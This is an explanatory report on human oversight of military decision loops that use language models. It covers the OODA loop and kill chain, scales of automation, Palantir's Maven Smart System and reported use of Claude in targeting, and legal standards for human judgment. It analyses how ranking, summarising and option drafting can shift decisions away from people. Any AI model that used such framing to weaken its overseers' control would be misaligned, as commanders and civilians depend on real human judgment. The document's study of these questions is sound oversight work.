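# Human oversight of military decision loops that use language models: speed against human control

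## What a military decision loop is and what language models do in it

A military decision loop is the repeated cycle in which an armed force gathers information, interprets it, decides what to do and acts. Until recently, people did most of the interpreting and nearly all of the drafting. Some armed forces, most visibly that of the United States, now give part of that work to large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. The models summarise intelligence and help to propose targets and draft plans, which shortens the time between detecting something and acting on it. Human oversight means the arrangements that keep a person in charge of what the force does. This oversight takes time, but armed forces buy the software largely to save time.

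### The loop and the kill chain

The usual description of the cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who devised it to explain air combat. He split it into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Suppose a drone films a lorry under trees near a front line. An analyst notices the lorry (observe). She works out from its shape and a report of rocket fire in the area an hour earlier that it is a rocket launcher and not a farm vehicle (orient). A commander decides whether to shell it, send aircraft, or leave it alone to see where it goes (decide). A battery then fires or holds fire (act), the drone films what happens, and the cycle starts again. Boyd held that the side that completes this cycle faster gains the advantage, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

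Orientation is the most important step in his theory. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes it as the step that gives data meaning, through a mixture of culture, experience, training and analysis. The lorry example shows why it matters, because few commanders will go back and consider a farm vehicle once an analyst has said "rocket launcher".

The kill chain is roughly the same cycle for a single target, in finer steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The drone finds the lorry. Analysts fix it by establishing what it is and exactly where it is. They track it to keep the location current. In the "target" step, staff match a weapon to it, check who else is nearby and whether the rules allow a strike, and obtain approval. The battery engages it. Somebody then assesses whether the launcher still works and what else the shells hit.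 An error at the "fix" step carries through all the later steps unless someone at one of them rechecks the original evidence.

### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the different things called military AI, dates such systems to the 1970s. Early ones relied on hand-built decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. These are not new either, and the survey's examples include the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions.

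The American targeting software discussed below is advisory. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter about the contractor Palantir, contrasts it with the UN's description of an autonomous weapon, which covers only systems that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being". The newsletter also retells a case that shows how little this distinction settles about human control. Before a 2019 strike at Barisha, in Syria, the software picked out a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground then ordered the attack. The decision was his, but without the software's alert he might never have considered that vehicle.

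A tool that only recommends can still influence who is struck through what it shows people and how it presents it. People judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented (psychologists call this a framing effect), so a risk score or a place near the top of a list influences the choice before anyone has weighed the evidence. Wood and colleagues give the example of Lavender, an Israeli database that scores individuals on their phone, messaging and social-media patterns and on how often they move house, then ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. If those accounts are right, an officer who approves names from the top of the list has real authority over each name but very little over how the list was compiled and ranked.

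Wood and colleagues go further and suggest that autonomous weapons may raise fewer worries of this sort than recommending tools do. With a narrowly limited weapon, the main question is whether it works reliably, whereas a target-recommending system lets people offload the morally and legally weighty part of the job while still appearing to do it. A reviewer can reject a bad recommendation before it harms anyone, but this advantage exists only where reviewers actually do reject recommendations. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will tend to follow the machine without further scrutiny, especially under time pressure. Researchers call this tendency automation bias when it persists even against available evidence.

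### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves, so the battery in the example does not fire until the commander gives the order. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as when a sailor supervises a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene, as when a radar-hunting munition is launched with no link back to its launcher.

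The phrases are useful but imprecise. A single weapon can switch from one arrangement to another in mid-flight. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module which, the firm claims, lets a drone complete a precise attack after electronic warfare has cut its link. The pilot is in the loop until the jamming starts and out of it afterwards, although she chose the mission. A headquarters can also use several arrangements at once. Its software may detect vehicles without supervision and rank them under loose supervision, while a person must sign off before any gun fires. The claim "There is a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which step the human controls. Even with that detail, it doesn't cover what she knows or how long she has to decide.

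### What a language model adds

A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word from the words before it. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) explains that military users are interested mainly in the abilities that seem to come with next-word prediction, namely answering questions, summarising and drafting.

An image classifier, an older kind of military AI, works at the "observe" step. It takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score and a box around the object. A tester can run it on thousands of pictures with known contents and count familiar kinds of mistake, such as missing a lorry or labelling a bus as one. It doesn't interpret what the lorry is doing there. A language model works at the "orient" step and then drafts the options for "decide". Given the classifier's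 detection, two intercepted calls and a patrol report, it will write a paragraph on which unit the lorry probably belongs to and what that unit may do next. Most such paragraphs can't be checked against known answers, either because none exist or because they arrive too late, and false sentences read as smoothly as true ones.

*Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (Delaporte, 2026) follows one demonstration of this through Boyd's four steps. The demonstration used Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's private data.

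- Observe: a vision algorithm detects unusual activity in sensor data and alerts an analyst.
- Orient: the analyst asks the assistant, in ordinary language, what the activity might be, and it cross-references the clues and suggests what kind of enemy unit is there.
- Decide: at the analyst's request it drafts several courses of action, meaning possible plans to put to a commander. In the demonstration these were an air strike, long-range artillery and a tactical team.
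- Act: it suggests approach routes and an allocation of electronic-warfare equipment for whichever plan wins.

This was a vendor's demonstration, not an operation, but the armed forces had already tried most of its parts separately. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* describes a US Pacific Air Forces team that used a model at a hackathon to summarise incoming mission reports, a job that otherwise took several operators and weeks of labour. The Marine Corps worked with the company Scale AI on Hermes, a model that helps planners pull data together, generate hypotheses and refine courses of action. The same article warns that hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods models sometimes produce, could be catastrophic even in a plain summary if senior commanders rely on it. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to look for low-risk uses, and Kathleen Hicks,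 then deputy secretary of defense, judged most commercially available systems not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

Delaporte argues that language models can help small units understand their situation and generate options quickly, so that they can act on their commander's intent without waiting for instructions, as Western armies say they want to. She stresses that a human still makes the final decision. That is true in the demonstration, but the analyst first learns of the enemy unit and the possible responses through the assistant's hypothesis and list of options. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that models trained on historical data may narrow the interpretation of a situation and reduce the number of options considered. A commander cannot easily notice that an option is missing if nobody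 has drafted it.

### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent loop of this kind runs on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, launched in 2017 because drones and satellites were collecting far more imagery than analysts could look at. Google left the project in 2018 after staff protests and Palantir took over the work, as *Banner and Backbone* recounts. A five-year contract in 2024 opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

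Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Speaking at the same event as Mazol, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

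Delaporte describes how Maven handles a detection, reproducing an account by Alex Hollings of the outlet Sandboxx News. Maven takes in video, still imagery, radar data and radio signals. Image classifiers pick out people, vehicles and equipment, place each on a map, and sort friendly forces from enemies and civilians. The system then proposes targets to its users, and a recommendation tool suggests a weapon for each one based on the type of munition, the flight time, what the available aircraft carry and where friendly troops are. Maven can then send the order onward. In a 2020 test it transmitted firing orders to a HIMARS rocket launcher, and by 2023 it was generating fire missions through the Army's artillery software during real operations. Users could therefore take a target such as the lorry under the trees from "find" to "engage" within Maven.

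Hollings also writes that Maven can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour. Delaporte reports this figure second-hand, so it deserves caution. Even if accurate, it would measure how many targets the software can propose, not how many anyone has checked. There is also no good evidence so far that this kind of assistance spares civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found none in an analysis of early military AI in Somalia.

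Targeting is only part of what Maven now does. Stanley has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*) and that it also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Overseers should be wary of sentences that begin "Maven recommends" because they don't identify which of the platform's many functions is involved, and a mistake in a fuel estimate calls for very different safeguards from a mistake in a target nomination.

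### What is known about the language model inside Maven

The 2020 test firing and the 2023 fire missions both took place before the language model was added. According to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, work to integrate Claude, Anthropic's language model, began in late 2024.

Named officials have confirmed that the military uses language models, but they have confirmed little about what the models do. In March 2026, Stanley said the Pentagon would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, and that it was pursuing several other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon was moving because of a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully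 autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had left Anthropic's models "months ago". He added that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

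The details come from anonymous sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post account in which two sources familiar with the process said that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the Iran strikes, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and both companies declined to comment. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story that MyJoyOnline reposted, cites sources who said that officials organised satellite and drone imagery in Maven and then fed it to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. One source, who had seen a Palantir demonstration, said that officials often used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the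 chain of command.

Two news organisations, each with its own sources, report that language models help to identify targets, which seems credible. The accounts are hard to reconcile on timing. The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use in operations against Iran in the week before 5 October, but on that day a department official said that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's sources also said that much of this use ran through Maven, which Michael had said was moved long ago. Because a lawsuit is under way, several parties have reasons to slant their accounts.

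The Post's account also credits the whole output to Maven and Claude together, without specifying what the language model contributed. Maven's vision software already placed objects on a map, so the coordinates may not have come from Claude. This matters to an officer who approves a target, because a wrong location, a wrong ranking and a wrong written justification can come from different components, and each needs a different check. The model that writes the justification may also have changed since the officer last used the system, even though the screen looks the same.

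Under Boyd's theory, every force has a reason to complete the loop faster than its enemy, and each of these components helps it do so. The person at the end still has the power to approve, but she may have a finished brief, a ranked list and very little time, and under those conditions she can approve a target without having judged it. What must the human still be able to do for the decision to be under human control when the machine's part gets faster?

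## Finding where the decision is really made: the continuum from human to machine

A commander who approves a strike makes the last of a series of choices. Before the case reached her, a person or a program chose which vehicle to look at, which reports to consider with it and which responses to offer. Overseers therefore need to split the loop into its functions and place each one on the decision continuum, which runs from decisions people make alone to decisions machines make alone. Otherwise they can't tell which choices a person still makes or what that person would need to make them well.

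### Scales of automation

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. A robot that could do the whole job alone was beyond the technology of the time, so the two engineers described arrangements in between. Their table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint. In simplified wording, its ten levels are:

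1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
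10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

A human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, the human learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all. The phrase "in the loop" therefore covers both an officer who works from a complete set of options and one who can only approve or reject a single suggestion.

A single level of automation cannot describe a whole system, because a system does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting) and gives each its own level. A targeting system can search drone footage almost unaided and still leave the decision to fire entirely to an officer. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some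 of it. An analyst whose software finds the vehicles spends her day checking what it found instead of searching the footage herself.

Johnson and colleagues, who study how robots and people can work as teams, think that engineers have applied the ten levels too broadly. Sheridan and Verplank's title restricted the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole activities involving many people and machines. The order of the levels is also doubtful, because when a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are, the machine may have more power over the decision than the person who chooses. Johnson and colleagues also noticed a gap that would be serious in a weapon. At level 6 the computer must inform the person in time for her to stop it, yet the table lists no function for stopping.

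Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people took the levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes a later comment in which he doubted that dividing work between humans and automation could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". The levels still give overseers a useful common vocabulary for single steps. Averaging them into a grade for the whole system can mislead, because one step at level 7 can matter more than six at level 1.

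### Splitting the decision itself

The "decide" step has parts of its own. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, take the case of a fighter pilot hunting a missile battery. The authors, three US Air Force officers, divide her choice into four steps:

- She lists her alternatives, for example an attack from long range or a riskier one from close in.
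- She lists the possible results of each, such as destroying the battery and surviving, or destroying it and dying.
- She estimates how likely each result is under each alternative.
- She decides how much each result is worth, which means weighing a military gain against lives.

The remaining arithmetic is to multiply the value of each result by its probability, add up the products for each alternative, and take the alternative with the highest total. The values therefore have to be numbers. In the officers' example, a commander gives 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to the loss of one of her own fighters. Destroying one carrier without loss scores 1,000. So does destroying two carriers while losing two fighters, since 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. If she clearly prefers one of these outcomes, her numbers don't match her preferences and she has to change them.

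DeWees and colleagues would give the first three steps to algorithms, with occasional human input, and keep the fourth for people. They argue that machines can explore more alternatives than a staff can, and that people are bad at probabilities, especially for chains of events. They add that a commander can enter her values in advance so that the system can act at machine speed when necessary.

E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* cites the three officers for the idea of a continuum between human and machine decisions, although they don't use the word "continuum". The article itself argues that a decision is the output of a process rather than a single moment. It compares the process to a recipe. If the cook uses chilli powder instead of nutmeg, the diner gets a different dish, even if she is free to decide whether to eat it.

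Military planning already worked this way before AI. US Army planners identify "decision points", moments when they expect the commander to face a key choice, and often attach prepared responses to them in what is essentially a spreadsheet. Suppose the plan is for the nearest battery to fire on any rocket launcher that comes within range of a certain bridge. The planners made most of that decision days earlier. If software now reports that a launcher is within range, that report settles most of what was left, and the commander gives an order that the planners and the software have largely determined. As E-International Relations points out, such mundane data processing can move decisions away from people even if no machine is allowed to fire.

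### Five levels and what each does to judgment

The ten-level scale describes what the machine does and leaves out what happens to the person. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, try to supply this. Their table sets out five levels of autonomy, with the typical effect on human thinking at each, the danger that follows and the kind of engagement needed to counter it. In condensed wording:

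| Level | System function | Human role | Cognitive effect | Operational risk | Required engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Better informed, still in control of the analysis | Overconfidence in results that rest on data | Actively interpret and validate the output |
| 2. Advisory | Puts options in order, predicts outcomes, shapes courses of action | Holds primary authority, with structured reliance on AI | Framing colours perception before deliberation starts | Fewer choices in view; bias enters early | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
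| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them within set bounds | Oversees and may intervene | Hands over mental work and engages less deeply | Passive monitoring; machine-driven action comes to seem normal | Fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts independently within defined missions | Exercises authority earlier, in design and authorisation | Defers to a system that seems reliable | Responsibility spreads across the system's life cycle | Ethical limits and accountability built into the system |
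| 5. High autonomy | Directs and adapts its own actions in complex settings | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Human judgment is absent from the point of action | Unclear attribution, escalation, confused command | Institutional control, validation before deployment, limits in doctrine |

Most military uses of language models that officials or reporters have described are at the assistive and advisory levels, since the models summarise, rank and draft. The advisory level is more worrying because the damage occurs before the reviewer starts to deliberate. She can think hard about everything on her screen and still miss what the system left out. The remedy for this level, questioning the model's logic, is also difficult to apply because users usually cannot tell why a language model gave a particular answer.

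In Annett and Giordano's view, risk grows when human engagement weakens, and more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk. A closely supervised system at level 3 may therefore be safer than an advisory one that everybody has stopped questioning. This is plausible, but their table is a reasoned classification, not an experimental result. They write that machine-selected options have already narrowed choice before any human review in early intelligence and surveillance systems, but they name no study. Like the older scale, the levels don't fit an entire platform well, since a platform such as Maven would be at several levels at once.

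### "Near the loop" and authority that moves

Each function can have its own place on the continuum, and a force can move it during an operation. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that forces should do this, treating the human's position as a command choice. In her account, a human in the loop gives legal clarity and control over escalation when a decision commits the force to a course of action, while a human on the loop can supervise without slowing the machine.

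Annett adds to these a human "near the loop", who continuously influences how the system frames a situation, the thresholds at which it reacts and the intent it serves. In a targeting cell, this could be the officer who sets how confident the software must be before it reports a vehicle as a launcher. She may never see an individual strike, though her setting affects all of them. In May, however, Annett and Giordano used the phrase differently in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. There the AI works within its own niche and people step into or onto the loop as circumstances require, so they take part in some cases instead of shaping every case from a distance. Anyone who reads "near the loop" in a proposal should check which meaning is intended.

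Their larger proposal is Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Its basic idea, as Annett put it in February, is that authority should move along the continuum as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. A slow, politically dangerous strike would need a person's approval, while a defensive system facing a salvo of missiles could act under supervision without waiting for approval. The April essay added compulsory human checkpoints once escalation reaches a defined threshold, model outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit.

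The May article argues that by the time an AI asks for approval of a particular strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets, so the final yes or no comes too late. Requiring approval at every intermediate step would lose the speed that made the software attractive. The article concludes that, instead of relying on checkpoints, commanders should put their intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weightings that apply all the time.

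They express this in the mathematics of signals. Some parts of a system's behaviour change slowly and others quickly, and *f* is the frequency of change. The commander's intent and policy limits are at the low end, and reactions to local events are at the high end. A(*f*) is the system's activity across that range. W(*f*) is a weighting function that holds the commander's priorities and limits. Applying it to A(*f*) strengthens some frequency bands and weakens others, much as an equaliser changes bass and treble. The result, S(*f*), is what the system does. A weighting might keep the long-term aim of protecting a bridge at full strength while damping the software's rapid switching between possible targets.

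The notation looks more precise than it is. Annett and Giordano give no method for assigning a frequency to a real decision, such as whether to nominate a particular lorry as a target, or for checking that W(*f*) contains what the commander meant. They define S(*f*) as the realised behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the figure caption. The April version is less ambitious but more useful to an overseer, who can find out whether a checkpoint exists and whether anyone has ever stopped an action there.

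The rule can also conflict with itself. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short, but a launcher beside a school that may fire within two minutes meets both conditions. A force that adopts movable authority has to decide in advance which condition takes priority, or the software's default settings will determine it.

### The lorry under the trees, step by step

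The example of the lorry that a drone filmed near the front line illustrates such a map. In this example, a headquarters that already has an image classifier adds a language model. The case is invented and the levels are approximate, but each task is one that vendors have demonstrated, armed forces have tried or reporters have described.

| Step | Before the language model | After it | Level before and after |
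|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifier flags the lorry; analyst confirms it | No change | 4, then 4 |
| Fusion | Analyst compares the image with intercepted calls and patrol reports | Model picks the relevant reports and writes one interpretation; analyst reads it | 1, then 4 |
| Nomination | Targeting officer writes the case for treating the lorry as a target | Model drafts the case, which goes forward if the officer signs | 1, then 5 |
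| Ranking | Targeting staff put the day's nominations in order | Model reorders the list as reports arrive; staff see the new order | 1, then 7 |
| Option drafting | Planners work out possible responses | Model drafts three; planners tidy the wording | 1, then 3 |
| Approval | Commander chooses | Commander chooses | 1, then 1 |
| Strike | Battery crew fires on her order | No change | 1, then 1 |

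The rows for approval and strike are the same before and after, so an official who described only those two could truthfully report that a human decides and that nothing has changed. Four of the other five rows have changed, and ranking has changed the most. Nobody would normally call ranking a decision about force, but it determines whether the lorry comes to the commander's attention this morning or never.

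Option drafting moved less far, but it shows how a human can still give approval while the model chooses the options. Previously, a planner might have suggested leaving the lorry alone because it could lead the drone to an ammunition depot. The model drafts three options: rocket fire, an air strike and an attack drone. The commander can pick any of them or reject them all. She could also ask about the depot, but she would have to think of it herself, and a finished brief gives her little reason to. In the Palantir demonstration described earlier, none of the three courses of action was to leave the enemy unit alone either.

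Mistakes made at earlier steps also reach the commander, in a form that can mislead her. Suppose that at the fusion step the model leaves out a patrol report of farmers moving hay along that road. Its interpretation, the nomination, the ranking and the options then all treat the lorry as a launcher. She sees four documents that agree and may take this for corroboration, although all four rest on the same reading of the evidence.

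The example raises a problem for the division of labour that DeWees and colleagues propose. The machine lists the alternatives and the human values them, but she cannot value a response that is missing from the list. They make a good point that a machine may produce an option a tired staff has missed. The model might have suggested jamming the launcher's radio link when no planner had. They also had in mind something more thorough than a language model's three fluent paragraphs with no probabilities. Their proposal depends on simulation that can explore many alternatives and attach probabilities to them, and they admitted in 2021 that the technology had a long way to go. They also wanted developers to show that the lists carried no bias towards wanton destruction. Letting machines draft the options is easier to defend where a planner can add to the list and sometimes does.

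Having the planner and the model generate options together may not help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment in which people and a computer shared a dynamic control task, found that performance was worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The experiment used a laboratory task and long predates language models, so it can't settle how a modern planning staff would perform. But it is a reason not to assume that a planner who edits a machine's list adds her strengths to the machine's.

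Although its row didn't change, detection operates at two levels. The classifier works at level 4 when it suggests vehicles for the analyst to confirm. When it flags nothing, it works at level 8, because the analyst finds out what it missed only if she checks the footage herself. She can't do that if the system deletes the footage or never transmits it.

The steps after the strike can fail in a similar way. In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano warn that the data systems behind a decision may also supply the account of what happened, so that people infer the outcome instead of observing it. If the model that called the lorry a launcher also writes the damage report, the report may well read "launcher destroyed". The mistake is then recorded as a success, and the next interpretation may draw on that record.

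To map a real headquarters this way, an overseer has to follow actual cases through it, because the manual describes only what people are supposed to do. At each step she can ask who was able to add, remove or reorder something, and when anyone last did. If no planner can remember adding an option of their own, the step belongs closer to the machine end than the manual places it. She also has to redraw the map whenever the force changes the model or its settings.

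### What "in the loop" leaves out

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues against using the phrase to evaluate military AI at all. His first objection is that nobody can say where a loop begins and ends. He compares it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. If the loop is defined as driving the car, the driver is in it. If it is defined as managing speed and distance, she is only on it, although she is doing the same things. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI ethics, makes the same complaint. In the lorry example, the commander is in the loop if it is drawn around firing, but for practical purposes nobody is in it if it is drawn around the drafting of options.

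DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for what the person does. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down. An operator certifies the target but typically has little time before the gun fires, and a former operator described the job as pressing a button at the limits of human reaction time. DiNapoli also cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who count nine roles that a human in a loop may have. The phrase covers all nine, which include correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame and keeping a job in human hands.

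"On the loop" is no better. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins doubts that someone watching an active system could pause, question and stop it the way the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system, and that it positions humans in relation to the machine when the machine should be subordinate to them. A step-by-step map answers the first objection if it includes the people who set thresholds and wrote the model's instructions. It also makes boundaries less arbitrary, because an overseer has to name each step before placing it.

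However, the map does not supply the missing standard. An officer who signs a nomination after an hour with the evidence and one who signs after five seconds are both at level 5. The continuum shows where humans make decisions, but overseers have to find out separately whether those people have the time, information and independence to decide properly. Overseers don't need to ban the old phrase, as long as they name the step it refers to.

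### Who answers for authority that moves

If authority over a step can pass between the commander and the software as conditions change, it may be hard to establish afterwards which of them held it when a mistake happened. Annett and Giordano concede much of this, writing that as autonomy rises, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and attribution becomes less clear. Their table lists diffuse responsibility as the main risk at level 4.

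Confusion over who is in control can be deadly even without AI. On 21 August 2017, as DiNapoli recounts, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was crossing the Singapore Strait in a backup steering mode that allowed other stations to take over the steering unilaterally. Control passed by accident from the helm to another station, the lee helm. The crew became confused about who was steering, and as they tried to regain control, the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker and ten sailors died in the collision.

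The Navy's first report blamed the collision on complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedure, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the new touch-screen system made the crew's errors more likely. According to press reporting that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system has faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in the crew's position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

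In the Breaking Defense article, Annett and Giordano reply that commanders should answer not only for individual decisions but also for the architecture, including its constraints, its validation and the conditions for transferring authority. DeWees and colleagues similarly hold that a decision-maker remains ethically responsible as long as the value trade-offs can be traced back to her.

The reply works for part of the problem. Armed forces hand over authority at every change of watch, and responsibility stays clear if the officer taking over says so and someone writes down the time. Movable authority can work the same way if a named officer sets the rules for each transfer, everyone who gives up or receives control must confirm it, and a log records who held which step and when. The destroyer's backup mode let another station take the steering without the helmsman's consent.

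It works less well for the strike itself. An officer who sets a ranking rule in March can fairly answer for the rule. But she did not judge the lorry in June, had never heard of the patrol report about the hay, and could not have known that the rule would fit this case badly. Calling her responsible gives investigators someone to question, but it doesn't mean that anyone used their judgment when the decision was made. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability in systems that combine people with AI, which suggests that better design won't remove the difficulty altogether.

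In the McCain case, the board traced part of the cause to the design, but the crew still faced the charges. A doctrine that makes commanders and designers answerable for the architecture will change little if investigators stop at the last person who touched the controls. Until a force can show that its inquiries also examine commanders and designers, it has good reason not to let authority shift between people and software at any step where a mistake could kill someone, or at least to require a named person to accept the transfer before the software takes over.

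## What law and policy require of the human decision-maker

An officer can formally control a step and still do it badly, so an overseer needs a standard to judge her by. The law of armed conflict is the firmest standard because it binds everyone who plans or orders an attack, whatever software they use. National policies and the UN talks also refer to human judgment and control, but their terms are vaguer, and most apply only to weapons that choose targets themselves. They usually don't cover a language model that drafts a target nomination for a commander to sign.

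### What an attacker must know and weigh

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its basic duties as customary law.

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. In the example of the lorry under the trees, the commander therefore has to know what the lorry is and what it is doing now. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, she must treat him as one. A language model can weaken this protection by writing a fluent summary that omits doubt. If an analyst writes "possibly a launcher, partly hidden" and the model shortens this to "launcher", the commander does not see the doubt that should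 have protected the driver.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander needs to estimate the harm and the advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive. The law sets no formula for weighing them. The need to make these estimates is hard to reconcile with DeWees and colleagues' suggestion that a commander could enter her values in advance. She can decide beforehand how much she cares about civilian lives, but the advantage of destroying a particular launcher on a particular morning depends on facts that nobody has yet.

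The third duty, precautions in attack, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law requires less of an officer under rocket fire than of one planning tomorrow's strikes. Reading a fluent summary does not verify anything unless the reader has an independent reason to trust it. Software can also raise what the law requires. If a search through a week of patrol reports takes ten seconds, an officer who skips it has a poor excuse for missing the report about the farmers' hay.

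The protocol places these precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The planner who edited the wording of three machine-drafted options was planning an attack, so she has the same duty to take precautions as the commander. A force that trains only its commanders in the limits of a model leaves out planners, who share that duty.

The law doesn't treat every mistake as a violation. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tells CNN's Lyngaas that he expects a similar question in the inquiry into the US strike on a school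 at Minab, in Iran. Investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. Someone who relies on a tool without knowing how often it is wrong, or where its information comes from, will struggle to show that doing so was reasonable.

Lyngaas also reports that the law does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain armed forces may use AI. It requires people to take care but does not prescribe how, so governments and campaigners have tried to add a standard for human involvement.

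### Three phrases compared

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which reissued Directive 3000.09 of 2012, requires a weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". Because the requirement applies to the equipment's design, a system can meet it by giving people the opportunity to judge, even if they don't use that opportunity when they are busy. Other clauses narrow this gap somewhat. The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise that judgment, and anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

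Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. States have never agreed on a definition. Article 36's definition requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, the chance to act and intervene in time, and someone accountable for the result. Unlike the American phrase, it covers the person as well as the machine, so even a well-designed system fails if its user lacks information or time.

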